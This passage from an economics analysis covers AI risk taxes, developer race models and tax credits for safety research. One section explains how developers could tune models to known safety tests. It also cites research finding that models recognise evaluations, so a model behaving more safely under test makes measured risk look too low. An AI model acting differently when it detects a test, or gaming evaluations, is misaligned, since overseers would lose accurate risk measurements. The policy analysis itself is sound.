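Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, studied what happened when owners of underground fuel tanks began to pay insurance premiums based on risk. In the late 1980s, federal rules required tank owners to have at least $1 million of cover for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds that typically charged $100 per tank a year, whatever the tank's condition. By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax to sustain its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims and required owners to buy private insurance from July 1995.

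Private premiums varied widely. In 2004, one large insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A double-walled tank cost about $3,000 more to buy than a single-walled one, but saved its owner more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, at present value.

The number of leaks reported each year in Michigan fell from 6.5 per 100 facilities in 1990–94 to 2.6 in 1996–2003. In Illinois, it fell from 5.2 to 2.8. Michigan's extra decline was equal to 23 percent of its original rate, or about 3,200 fewer leaks over eight years. The estimated savings in cleanup costs were about $400 million. Michigan had more room to improve because it started with older tanks and more leaks, but that does not explain why its rate was lower than Illinois's in most years after the change. Similar shares of facilities closed in the two states, so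 closures do not explain the difference either.

This is good evidence that prices can change precautions when insurers know what makes an accident likely. Insurers could see a tank's age and construction, and they had learned from thousands of leaks how much each mattered. Assessors of AI risk have no comparable record of catastrophes.

Workers' compensation insurance often uses experience rating, which bases an employer's premium on its past claims. In California, an employer's rating compares three years of its claims with those of similar employers. *Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a study done for the bureau that runs California's system, found that employers' claims per dollar of payroll fell 17 percent in their first year in the system, relative to similar employers outside it. The effect lasted throughout the three years studied. Among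 employers already in the system, those whose rating went from better to worse than average later reduced their claims by up to 8 percent more than the others.

When premiums depend on claims, an employer can save money by discouraging workers from claiming as well as by preventing injuries, so a fall in claims does not necessarily mean fewer injuries. *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation* (Tompa, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues, 2013) examined 21,558 firms in Ontario before and after the province tied premiums much more closely to claims in 2004. Claims fell, but they had already been falling, and the link to experience rating appeared for only some kinds of claim. Tompa and colleagues suggest that firms may have been managing claims and costs. AI developers could respond similarly to a tax on measured risk, by improving their scores without making their systems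 safer.

### When the measurement is wrong

A developer responds to how much its tax bill falls when it becomes safer, and some errors in measuring risk don't change this incentive. If an assessor's risk estimates are sometimes too high or too low but correct on average, a developer that cares only about its average payoff will act as if they were exact.

Random errors do more damage if a developer can choose its assessor. Suppose each assessment is equally likely to show half or one and a half times the true risk. A single assessment would be right on average, but a developer that could commission three and submit the lowest would report, on average, only 62.5 percent of the true risk. Its tax, and so its incentive to reduce risk, would fall in the same proportion. A government could prevent this by appointing the assessor itself.

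If assessments always show half the true risk, the effective tax rate is also halved. In the numerical example, the chance of disaster then falls to 17.6 percent instead of 16.1 percent. If assessments show a tenth of the true risk, the chance barely falls, to 19.1 percent. A government that knew the size of the error could raise the rate to compensate. But experts' estimates of AI risk differ by far more than a factor of two, so a government might not know whether to raise or lower the rate.

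Developers can also create the error by tuning their models to the test. A company might train its model to refuse the dangerous requests in a known set of tests but not similar requests worded differently. In the example, halving its score would save a developer at least 4 percent of the prize, so tuning would be profitable if it cost less than that. If both developers did it, the official estimate of the chance of disaster would be 9 percent when the real chance was 17.6 percent. Raising the tax would increase the reward for both real safety and tuning. Tests that developers have not seen would make tuning harder.

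A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from ordinary use much better than chance, though less well than people could. If a model behaves more safely when it detects a test, its measured risk will be too low even if the developer has done nothing dishonest. A tax based on measured risk also gives the developer a financial reason not to fix the problem.

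Averaging scores over several years would reduce random error, but it would delay the reward for becoming safer. Workers' compensation schemes already differ on this. IWH, a Canadian research institute, compared British Columbia with Ontario and reported that one excellent year has little effect on an employer's premium in British Columbia, where the employer must sustain a good record for many years to lower its premium substantially. An AI developer may replace its model within months, so a long average would tax it largely on systems it no longer used.

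### Developers who disagree about the danger

A developer may also think the official estimate is too high. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a single developer that can release an AI system to everyone or first test it on a limited number of users. After the test, the developer decides whether to release the system more widely or withdraw it. The paper compares this beta test with Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

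The developer in this model bears little or none of the harm its system does to the public. Suppose 1,000 people would each pay 100 to use the system, and each user causes some harm to everyone. If the developer suffers as much as one member of the public, it will release the system immediately if it expects each user to harm each person by no more than 100. Once everyone's losses are counted, immediate release is worthwhile only if that expected harm is below about 0.1. A developer that suffers none of the harm will release the system immediately however dangerous it is.

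A tax on the harm that occurs solves this problem if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk. But an optimistic developer expects to pay little tax and releases too readily. A tax on the regulator's estimate of the harm works better, since the developer has to pay it regardless of its own beliefs. Those beliefs still affect what the developer expects to learn from the test, and therefore how many people it includes. To correct for this, the regulator would have to know what the developer believes, and the developer could lower its tax by pretending to be more worried than it is.

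Guerreiro and colleagues find that a fixed tax per user can still produce the right release decision after the test if the regulator charges nothing when the system is worth releasing and the whole sale price when it is not. Before the test, this tax gives the right number of test users only on average across developers with different beliefs. A cap on the number of test users, followed by approval or withdrawal based on the results, gives the right outcome whatever the developer believes. A tax that jumped when the developer exceeded the cap would have the same effect.

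The paper also covers the case of a developer that cannot pay more in tax than it earns from sales in the same period. A tax on actual harm then produces neither the right test nor the right decision after it. A tax on expected harm still produces the right decision after the test, but not the right test. This supports taxing developers before an accident happens, but also suggests that a tax may not be enough on its own while the risk is poorly understood.

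These results take the regulator's beliefs as correct, so a regulator that is wrong about the danger will set both the wrong cap and the wrong tax. The model also has no rival developer, so the developer can wait for test results without falling behind in a race. With a rival, the same cap would have to apply to both, or the company that waited could lose to the one that did not. A government could use such a cap to collect evidence from a limited release, then tax the remaining risk when the developer released the system more widely.

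## How large the tax must be when winning is worth a great deal

A corrective tax scaled to risk would set its rate at the harm that a disaster would do to everyone else. In a race, this rate can be too low, because a developer still gains by taking chances of winning away from its rivals.

### What a month is worth to a racing lab

Gan's model shows how much difference this can make. Suppose one of three identical labs puts more computing power into research and finishes a month sooner. It benefits in two ways:

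- It earns its money sooner. This is worth *r*, the monthly discount rate, which Gan assumes is 0.25 percent.
- It is more likely to win the prize. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against any one rival by *e*^κ, and κ is 0.075. A lab that is level with two others has a 33.3 percent chance of winning, and a month's lead raises this to 35 percent. The prize makes up a share π of everything the labs stand to gain, here half. (The labs split the rest equally, whoever wins.) The extra chance is therefore worth about 2.5 percent of what the lab stands to gain.

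In total, the month is worth 2.75 percent of the lab's stake. But finishing sooner also leaves less time for safety research, which raises the cumulative hazard. Let *V* be the amount by which the hazard would rise if all three labs finished a month sooner. One lab acting alone adds only a third of *V*, and it counts only the damage to its own stake. It therefore keeps speeding up until a third of *V* reaches 2.75 percent, which makes *V* equal to 8.25 percent. In general, with *N* labs, a racing lab accepts one more month of delay only if

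*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

The formula gives 0.25 for the discount rate, 0.50 for the hazard externality and 7.5 for the contest, the same split as in the first section. If a common rule delayed all three labs by a month, only *r* would remain, because one of them would still win the prize.

The contest and the hazard externality reinforce each other. The gain in winning chances is worth only 2.5 percent a month to a lab, but because the lab counts only a third of the danger, it takes three times as much danger to outweigh that gain. So when Gan removes the two effects one at a time, the separate results do not add up to the combined effect. The table compares the earlier results with those for a scenario with a lower starting risk. Figures marked "about" are calculated from shares that Gan reports.

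| | Hurdle for a month's delay (main scenario) | Chance of catastrophe | Hurdle (lower-risk scenario) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 8.25% | 75% | 1.7% | 25% |
| Each lab bears all the hazard it creates | 2.75% | 33% | 0.6% | about 8% |
| No contest | 0.75% | 12% | 0.75% | about 10% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 6% | 0.25% | 4% |

### From the hurdle to a tax rate

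The formula implies how large a tax would have to be, though Gan does not study one. Let *W* be what a lab expects to earn from the race, after allowing for delay and the chance of catastrophe. Without a tax, each unit of cumulative hazard costs the lab *W*. A corrective tax equal to the losses of its two rivals would add 2*W*, so hazard would cost the lab three times as much and the hurdle would fall from 8.25 to 2.75 percent. Lowering the hurdle to 0.25 percent would require hazard to cost the lab 33 times as much as it does without a tax. The tax would then have to be 32*W*, which is 16 times the corrective tax.

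| Tax per unit of cumulative hazard | Hurdle | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.25% | 75% |
| 0.8*W* | 4.5% | 49% |
| 2*W* (the two rivals' losses) | 2.75% | 33% |
| 10*W* | 0.75% | 12% |
| 32*W* | 0.25% | 6% |

Most of the reduction in risk comes from the early part of the tax. A tax of 0.8*W* is less than half the corrective tax, yet it lowers the risk by 26 percentage points. (The 49 percent figure comes from a case in which Gan makes the contest half as decisive, which produces the same hurdle.) Raising the tax from 10*W* to 32*W* lowers the risk by only 6 points.

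At the top rate, the tax would work much like a speed limit. If each lab's prospects were worth $1 trillion under the common rule, the tax would be $320 billion for every 0.01 of cumulative hazard. A lab that kept to the common pace would create about 0.02 of hazard over the whole race and owe $640 billion. One that kept racing at the original pace would create about 0.46 and owe almost $15 trillion, far more than it could pay. The government would have to collect the tax during the race, or stop the lab when it could no longer pay.

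These rates count only the labs' own losses. Suppose a catastrophe would also do ten times as much harm to the public as to the three labs together. Adding 30*W* for the public would raise the corrective tax from 2*W*, which covers only the harm to rival labs, to 32*W*. That is exactly enough to bring the labs to their common rule. It would still be too low from the public's point of view, since losses that large would justify going even slower than the labs would choose together (leaving aside whatever the public gains from having AI sooner).

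### How much depends on the scenario

Gan's inputs are illustrative values, not estimates, and the multiple of 33 is sensitive to them. If the starting risk is 25 percent, a tax of about 6*W* is enough to match the common rule, because hazard needs to be only about seven times as costly to each lab. The corrective tax of 2*W* would lower the risk from 25 to about 8 percent, which is four-fifths of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

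The contest matters less in this scenario because Gan fits κ to the same assumed pace in both scenarios, and labs that face less danger need less incentive to race at that pace. If the starting risk is below about 12 percent, the discount rate and the hazard externality are more than enough to explain the assumed pace without any contest. The calculation therefore cannot be used to measure how strong the contest between real labs is.

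If the discount rate were 0.5 percent a month instead of 0.25, the labs would accept less delay even under a common rule, and the multiple would fall from 33 to about 17. The assumed pace also doesn't determine κ and π separately, because a small prize that depends heavily on speed can produce the same race as a large prize that depends on it less. A government might respond differently to the two cases.

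A government could also try to remove the contest. In Gan's model, labs slow to the pace of the common rule if each publishes every capability finding immediately, because no lab can get ahead and each lab's research advances the frontier for the whole industry. In practice, publication would fall short of this because labs could delay it or hold back their best work. Rivals abroad could also use whatever the labs published.

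### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter anyone

In Gan's model, a lab that slows down makes the world somewhat safer, so the danger gives it at least some reason to hold back. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies a race in which it has none. Two players, which could be companies or countries, are close to deploying artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy pays a cost *I* and has a system worth *P* if it turns out to be safe, which happens with probability *a*. If it is unsafe, both players lose *D*. The player that comes second gets a share *S* of the system's value, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The expected payoffs are

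Leader: (1 − *S*)*aP* − (1 − *a*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SaP* − (1 − *a*)*D*

A player would rather lead than follow if the first payoff is larger than the second. The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − *a*)*D*, appears in both, so it cancels out. What remains is

(1 − 2*S*)*aP* > *I*

The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect whether a player chooses to lead or follow, because a player that holds back gives up the prize and is still exposed to the same disaster.

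For example, let *I* be 10, *a* be 0.8, *D* be 200 and *S* be 0. Leading is better than following once the prize is worth more than 12.5. But the leader expects a gain only if the prize is worth more than 62.5, and the two players together expect one only if it is worth more than 112.5. At a prize of 50, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower expects to lose 40, so each hurries to lead. Tan calls the range from 12.5 to 62.5 the "suicide region". Doubling *D* raises the top of the range to 112.5 and leaves the bottom unchanged, so a worse catastrophe widens the region. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found firms racing at an expected loss, but only when there were enough firms.

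### The charge that restores restraint

A charge on the leader alone does not cancel out. If the leader owes *L* when its system proves unsafe, it prefers to lead only if the prize exceeds [*I* + (1 − *a*)*L*]/*a* (with *S* still at 0). Raising this threshold to 112.5, the level best for the two players together, requires an *L* of 400, or 2*D*.

A corrective tax would be only *D*, the loss to the other player, because the leader already bears its own loss. But in this race the leader's own loss does not restrain it, since it expects to suffer the same loss if its rival deploys, so the charge has to equal both losses, or 2*D*. A charge of *D* would raise the threshold to 62.5, so nobody would deploy at an expected loss, but the leader would still deploy sooner than the two players would choose together. Tan presents 2*D* as the charge that closes the suicide region, although *D* is enough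 by Tan's definition of the region. If the catastrophe also caused the public a loss of 2,000, the right charge would be 2,400 and the corrective tax 2,200. The difference between the two matters less when most of the harm falls on people outside the race.

Nobody could collect this money after a global catastrophe, so Tan would make developers deposit it in advance, in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond. They would forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm followed. In the equations, by contrast, the leader pays only if its system is unsafe. A payment the leader was certain to make could be much smaller. In the example it would be 80, the amount a risk-scaled tax would collect at a rate of 400 and a measured risk of 20 percent.

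Tan acknowledges that no company or country could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. The figure makes more sense for severe disasters that people would survive, and a smaller deposit would still raise the threshold.

Sharing the prize works from the other side. If the follower gets a share

*S* = (1 − *a*)*D*/[*I* + 2(1 − *a*)*D*]

the threshold rises to the level that is best for both players without any charge. In the example, this share is 44 percent, and it approaches half as the catastrophe gets worse. With an equal split, neither player gains anything by going first. The Windfall Clause that Bova and colleagues studied gives money to causes that a losing developer may not care about, whereas here the money goes to the loser itself.

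If the follower received a quarter of the prize, the charge needed would also fall, from 400 to 175. The lower charge is less than the harm to the rival, so a corrective tax would be more than enough.

Confidence in one's own caution has the opposite effect. Suppose each player thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe but its rival's only 70 percent. Each then believes going first lowers the expected loss by 20, which is more than the cost of 10, so it would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. The necessary charge rises from 400 to 500. Under these beliefs, a worse catastrophe would make both players hurry more.

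*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a smaller payment to close the suicide region. An intermediary would arrange for labs to pool computing power and data, and would charge an ordinary corrective fee that exactly covered the extra catastrophe risk from the faster progress this allowed. Labs would pay because sharing resources is worth more to them than the fee, and because the intermediary could exclude any lab that bypassed it. The paper proves that the region closes in finite time in a simplified version of the race, provided that the intermediary starts work before capabilities are advancing too fast and that direct deals between labs are expensive to negotiate and verify.

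### When danger does stop a race

Two models by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh lead to a very different conclusion about shared danger. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance their technology until they choose to stop for good. Developing more advanced technology creates a risk of disaster, but once both firms stop, the risk ends and they keep earning money from what they have built.

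Suppose firms can observe each other perfectly, and the technology has become so dangerous that a firm would stop if its rival had already stopped. Either firm can then end the race by stopping, because its rival will see this and stop too. Every equilibrium ends the race by this point, and a higher risk brings the point sooner. In one of the paper's numerical examples, stopping together is worth ten times a firm's current profit per period, while racing forever is worth 1.2 times that profit.

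This good outcome depends on how quickly each firm learns that its rival has stopped, and on how much the firms trust each other. In the same example, racing forever also becomes an equilibrium if the news takes more than 15 periods on average to arrive. Suppose instead that it takes two periods on average, but each firm fears that its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop. The paper's formulas then imply that both firms always race if each puts the chance of a reasonable rival below about 9 percent. From about 9 to 17 percent, they may either stop at once or race forever. Above that, racing forever becomes less likely as that chance rises, and at 50 percent, two reasonable firms race forever at most 4 percent of the time.

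In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms can slow down, pause and start again. Safety knowledge improves at a steady speed *g*, where 1 is the fastest that a firm can develop its technology. There is no danger until the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety knowledge can support. Each unit of a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and each unit of its rival's progress lowers it at a rate β. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race:

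- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), firms that start level cannot keep to the safe pace in the equilibria the paper focuses on. This cutoff is the extra profit growth that both firms get if both race.
- Between this and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and keeping to the safe pace are equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, keeping to the safe pace is an equilibrium and always racing is not. This cutoff is the extra growth that one firm gets by racing when its rival will race anyway.

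In one of the paper's examples, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 and the effective hazard is 0.9. Each firm gets 0.40 from keeping to the safe pace and 0.34 from racing, so both prefer the safe pace. But a firm that expects its rival to race will race too.

### Why the models disagree

Tan and the *Racing to Ruin* model differ mainly in what happens when one player holds back. In Tan's comparison, the rival deploys immediately and the danger is unchanged. In *Racing to Ruin*, the rival can see that the firm has stopped and can stop too, which removes the danger.

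Tan's payoffs allow for restraint once they include a third outcome, in which neither player deploys and neither loses anything. At a prize of 50, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower 40, so a player that trusted its rival to wait would wait as well. This holds only while the prize is too small to justify the danger. If both expect the prize to grow beyond 62.5, each expects the other to deploy at that point and wants to deploy slightly earlier. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier point, until the prize at which they deploy falls to 12.5. Shared danger can stop this race only if the players believe that the prize will never be worth the risk, or if something else keeps them from deploying when it is.

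In a model RAND published in 2025, unlike in Tan's, a large enough catastrophe makes cooperation stable. Tan gives a related explanation for this difference. The RAND players choose whether to cooperate before the race begins, while Tan's are already racing and each assumes the other will continue.

Restraint is also worth more in Fudenberg and Koh's models because both firms earn profits while they hold back. The follower in Tan's model gets almost nothing, so it has little to protect. If danger remained after firms stopped, the result in *Racing to Ruin* could reverse. A higher constant risk of disaster would leave firms with less of a future to lose, so they would race for longer.

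These differences lead to opposite predictions about how a smaller disaster would affect the race if it convinced everyone that the danger was greater than they had thought. Tan expects it to change little, or even to speed up the race if each player trusts itself more than its rival. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* predicts that learning the danger is greater would make restraint easier to sustain.

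### Whether a modest tax could tip the race

If racing and restraint are both equilibria, a government only needs a tax large enough to make racing unattractive to a firm that expects its rival to race, which may be far less than 32*W*. Fudenberg and Koh do not include a tax, but they note that firms would race under a narrower range of conditions if they took some of society's losses into account. A tax can have a similar effect.

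Suppose the government takes a fixed share of a firm's profits whenever its technology is ahead of what safety knowledge can support. In the example with an effective hazard of 0.9, the paper's formulas imply that with a share of just over 3 percent, a firm in the lead would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Two firms that are exactly level might still race, because neither can reduce the danger alone. At a hazard of 0.5, the share must exceed 17 percent. At a hazard of 0.25, where restraint is not possible without a tax, 10 percent makes it possible and 25 percent is needed to rule out constant racing. The parameters are arbitrary, but in general the tax can be small when the danger is already nearly enough to stop the race.

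A tax like the charge of 17 in the two-company race makes restraint possible without ruling out racing, so what each firm does depends on what it expects its rivals to do. The tax might slow the race if firms took it as a sign that their rivals would slow down, or it might just raise money while the race went on.

Some leaders of AI companies have talked as if they were in this position. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In September, Amodei called for slowing frontier development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk, among others, voiced support. Companies that preferred restraint but did not trust one another would be expected to make such statements. But a company risks little by supporting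 a pause it does not expect to happen, so the statements are weak evidence of what the companies would do.

Tipping is not possible in Gan's model, because each lab chooses its pace once and cannot respond to what the others do. A small tax there lowers the risk moderately, but the labs keep racing. Which model is more realistic depends on how quickly companies can see and respond to one another's progress. They can test a rival's released models, but they know much less about the ones it uses internally. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* shows that, at moderate levels of danger, restraint fails if firms can hide their progress for too long, because a firm that starts racing can build a lasting lead before the others react. A tax can partly make up for this. In the example with a hazard of 0.9, a 4 percent share of profits is enough to sustain restraint however long the delay, if the hazard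 stays constant once a firm is ahead of safety.

The tax would also have to come early enough. Even when restraint is an equilibrium, firms whose technology is already far ahead of safety knowledge keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and remaining exposed to danger in the meantime. A modest tax that might keep firms at a safe pace if they started near it might therefore do little if they were already moving much faster.

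## Tax credits and subsidies for verified safety work

A government can also lower the relative price of safety by paying for part of it, usually through a tax credit, which a company subtracts from its tax bill. The company reports what it spent on safety research and pays less tax if officials accept the claim. Judging the claim is the hardest step, because officials have to decide what counts as safety research and how much of it the company would have done anyway.

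### The proposals

The most specific plan is a short memo from March 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive*. The advocacy group proposed a credit of 25 percent on spending for AI security research and responsible development. A developer could claim it only if it

- spent more on such research than it had the year before
- published the findings, apart from details that would create a security risk
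- maintained a public Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company assesses the risks of its models and responds to incidents.

Eight kinds of research would qualify, including alignment (making AI systems act in line with human values), protection against attacks, fairness, data privacy and better ways for people and AI to work together. The US Treasury and Internal Revenue Service would run the credit and write the definitions, with advice from technical agencies. The credit would lapse after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

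*Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026), an article in the SMU Law Review, proposes a wider package that combines a credit for safety research with incentives for buyers of secure AI products. The package would also take tax benefits back from developers that prove unsafe and spend the money on public safety work. The 2025 draft, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Eyal and Arbel), listed escalating tax penalties as a separate mechanism. According to tax scholar Doron Narotzki's review of the draft, the research incentives would cover spending that officials can verify, such as staff training, alignment research and tests of how well a model resists attack.

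The model for the research credit is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave American drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, points out that those companies already had plenty of money. The credit changed where they spent the next dollar, and regulators have since approved hundreds of drugs for rare diseases. Arbel thinks AI labs likewise have the resources but put too little of them into safety, and cites OpenAI, which promised its safety team 20 percent of its computing power but gave it only 1 or 2 percent. The comparison is imperfect because the Act also gave companies seven years of exclusive sales, so the credit was not the only cause of the approvals, and because AI safety has no equivalent of the clinical trials a drug must pass.

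Arbel suggests a tax credit for buyers of AI services that pass a safety certification, for example 10 percent of the price of each token (the unit of text by which developers charge). If two services each charged $10 for the same work, the certified one would cost the buyer $9 after the credit. Foreign developers that wanted American customers would also have a reason to seek certification, much as foreign manufacturers redesigned appliances to qualify for American energy-efficiency incentives.

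Such a credit rewards a careful developer only through its sales. In the two-company race, suppose the credit raises the winner's prize by a fixed percentage if the winner took the precautions, and the developer captures the full benefit. Against a careful rival, taking precautions pays only if the credit exceeds 28 percent of the prize, because the developer's expected payoff has to rise from 50 to 64. Against a careless rival, the credit has to exceed 100 percent, because a careful company rarely wins and its expected payoff has to rise from 20 to 40. The fixed payment of 25 from the original example is enough in both cases, and costs the government half as much as a credit of 100 percent.

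Taking benefits back would be a weak deterrent on its own. If a developer had received $100 million in credits and had a 1 percent chance of a serious failure, its expected repayment would be $1 million, however much harm the failure might do. A developer that had claimed no credits would have nothing to repay, though the draft's surcharges for preventable risks could have applied to it too.

Arbel calls the use of rewards to turn market forces towards safety "catalytic regulation", and the approach extends beyond taxes. Under an "AI Safety Charter", companies that led on safety would get priority for government contracts and access to government data. A lab that patented a safety technique would have to license it to rivals at a modest price, so it would still earn something from the discovery. Safety researchers could also receive a presidential medal. To show that recognition can work,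 Arbel cites a federal workplace programme whose members have injury rates about half their industry's average, but this is not strong evidence because safer workplaces are more likely to join.

### What a credit does to the price of safety research

American tax law already subsidises research of every kind, including research that makes AI more capable. The Congressional Research Service report *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026) describes the two main benefits. A company can deduct research spending from its taxable income immediately, which saves 21 cents on each dollar at the 21 percent corporate tax rate. It can also claim the ordinary research credit, which is worth an average of 8.2 cents for each extra dollar of research.

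The deduction and the credit overlap, and a company has to give up part of one. Companies usually keep the full deduction and take 79 percent of the credit, according to Tax Stringer, a publication for New York accountants. The ordinary credit is then worth 6.5 cents, so a dollar of capability research costs a profitable company 72.5 cents after tax.

If safety research earns the same benefits plus a new 25 percent credit, and the same overlap rule applies, the new credit is worth 79 percent of 25 cents, or about 20 cents. A dollar of safety research then costs 52.8 cents. The table compares this with other designs.

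| How the law treats an extra dollar of research | Cost after tax | Compared with capability research |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research: deduction and ordinary credit | 72.5¢ | |
| Safety research: 25% credit added to both | 52.8¢ | 27% cheaper |
| Safety research: 25% credit replaces the ordinary credit | 59.3¢ | 18% cheaper |
| Safety research: extra 50% deduction added to both | 62.0¢ | 14% cheaper |
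| Safety research: 25% of spending becomes tax-free income, added to both | 67.3¢ | 7% cheaper |

The extra deduction adapts an idea from a forum post, *Tax incentives for AI safety*, which proposes letting a company deduct one and a half times the salaries of its safety researchers. The last row follows an example from the group that proposed the 25 percent credit. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel describes a developer that earns $1 billion, spends $40 million on qualifying research and may therefore treat $10 million of its income as tax-free. That would save it $2.1 million in tax, whereas a $10 million credit would save it up to $10 million, so the wording of the law would matter as much as the headline rate.

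The value of a safety credit also depends on which spending qualifies. *Federal Research Tax Credit* (Guenther 2022) explains that the ordinary research credit covers researchers' pay and rented computer time but not equipment that the company owns. If a safety credit followed the same rule, a lab that ran safety tests on its own chips would get no credit for the cost of the chips.

In the earlier worked example with two identical developers, making safety compute 27 percent cheaper lowers the chance of disaster from 19.6 to 17.9 percent. The developers also buy 6 percent more performance compute, a small offsetting effect.

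### Companies without taxable profit

These figures apply only if the company owes tax. A start-up lab that spends $3 billion a year and earns $2 billion owes none, so a dollar of safety or capability research costs it a full dollar. A 25 percent credit doesn't change either price that year.

The lab could save the credit, since American law lets companies carry unused research credits forward for up to 20 years. But at a discount rate of 10 percent, 25 cents in ten years is worth less than 10 cents now, and the lab will receive it only if it becomes profitable. Guenther cites a Treasury finding that companies cannot use roughly half of their research credits in the year they claim them. An existing exception lets small start-ups set up to $500,000 of credits against payroll taxes if their annual receipts are no more than $5 million.

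A refundable credit solves the problem because the government pays the unused part in cash. A dollar of safety research then costs the start-up 75 cents, while a dollar of capability research still costs a dollar. Haykel mentions this option, along with letting a loss-making developer sell its credit to a company that owes tax. Israel adopted a version of the refundable credit in 2026. According to EY (2026), companies there can receive unused research credits as a cash grant after four years, though that is a long wait for a company in an AI race.

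A non-refundable credit would make safety cheaper for established, profitable companies but not for their start-up rivals. Jensen and colleagues found that subsidising only one developer in this way can reduce safety, even if that developer is somewhat more careful than the others.

### Paying for work that would have happened anyway

Suppose a lab would spend $100 million a year on safety research without a tax credit and $130 million with a 25 percent credit. If the credit covers all of the lab's safety research, the government gives up $32.5 million to get $30 million of extra research. If the credit covers only spending above $100 million, the government gives up $7.5 million for the same extra research, because the lab still saves 25 cents on each additional dollar it spends.

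An incremental credit is meant to avoid paying for safety work a lab would have done anyway, so it pays only for spending above a base amount. Nobody outside the lab knows what it would have spent without the credit, so the obvious base is last year's spending, which the lab can influence. Under a 25 percent credit, a lab that spends an extra dollar this year earns 25 cents now but loses 25 cents next year, because its base rises by a dollar. If the lab expects to exceed its base every year, it gains only from getting the money sooner, which at a discount rate of 10 percent reduces the effective credit to about 2 percent.

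A lab can also shift work between years. If it would normally spend $100 million every year, it could alternate between $50 million and $150 million and collect $25 million in tax credits every second year without doing any additional research. Where safety budgets are growing quickly, much of the increase over last year would have happened without the credit.

The Americans for Responsible Innovation memo would require a lab's safety spending to exceed the previous year's, but it doesn't specify whether the credit would cover all of that spending or only the increase. If it covered all of it, a lab that spent $40 million last year would get nothing for spending $40 million again, but just over $10 million for spending $40.1 million. This version would mostly pay for existing work. The whole credit would also depend on the last $100,000, which a lab might find by relabeling other spending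 as safety work.

The ordinary research tax credit has had difficulty targeting new research for decades. Its most widely used version pays 14 percent of a company's research spending above half of its average research spending over the previous three years. A company that spends a steady $100 million gets $7 million, or 7 percent. If it spends an extra dollar, it gets 14 cents at first but loses about 7 cents over the next three years because its base rises. That leaves about 7 cents, the same rate the company gets on research it was already doing. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the credit targets new research no better than a flat credit would.

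An older version of the credit uses a base that the company cannot easily influence. For long-established companies, the base depends on their ratio of research spending to sales in 1984–88. Those ratios are now so out of date that nearly all companies fall under a backup rule, which sets the base at half of current research spending.

For AI safety, the base could be a fixed share of the lab's total research spending. Suppose a 25 percent credit covered safety spending above 5 percent of the total. A lab that grew without changing its priorities would not earn a higher rate of credit, and each extra dollar of capability research would reduce the credit by 1.25 cents, in effect a small tax on that research. The share would have to be close to what labs already spend on safety. If it were much higher, most labs would be too far below the base for the credit to give them any incentive.

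Extra spending may not bring a matching increase in research, either. Wages make up about 70 percent of the costs that qualify for the ordinary credit, and Guenther warns that companies may use the credit to pay their researchers more for the same work. This is a particular risk in AI safety, where experienced researchers are scarce, although higher pay should eventually attract more people to the field.

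Tax credits increase research overall. Older studies found that a 1 percent cut in the cost of research raised spending on it by about 1 percent, while recent studies found increases of 2 to 4 percent. At those rates, making safety research 27 percent cheaper would raise spending on it by about 27 to 108 percent. But the studies cover ordinary corporate research and smaller price changes, and none measures how companies respond when competing for a prize as large as the one AI labs expect.

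### Relabelling ordinary work as safety

With a 25 percent credit, a company saves about 20 cents on every dollar of ordinary research it manages to report as safety research. A lab that relabelled 5 percent of a $10 billion annual research budget would save nearly $100 million a year without becoming any safer.

The most detailed evidence that companies relabel other spending as research to get tax breaks comes from China. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied a programme called InnoCom, which cuts a company's income tax rate to 15 percent if its research spending reaches a set share of sales. From 2008 the normal rate was 25 percent, and the threshold was 3 percent of sales for large firms, 4 percent for medium-sized ones and 6 percent for small ones. Economists call such a threshold a notch, because the tax bill drops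 all at once when a firm crosses it. A large firm with sales of 1 billion yuan, a taxable profit of 80 million and research spending of 25 million would reach the threshold by relabelling 5 million of other spending as research. It would save 8 million in tax without doing any new research.

Chen and colleagues used about 1.2 million annual tax records of manufacturers from 2008 to 2011. Many firms reported research spending right at the threshold for their own size, but not at the thresholds for other sizes. The researchers compared the actual distribution with a smooth one and estimated that the programme raised reported research in 2011 by 25 percent among large firms near the threshold, 17 percent among medium-sized ones and 10 percent among small ones.

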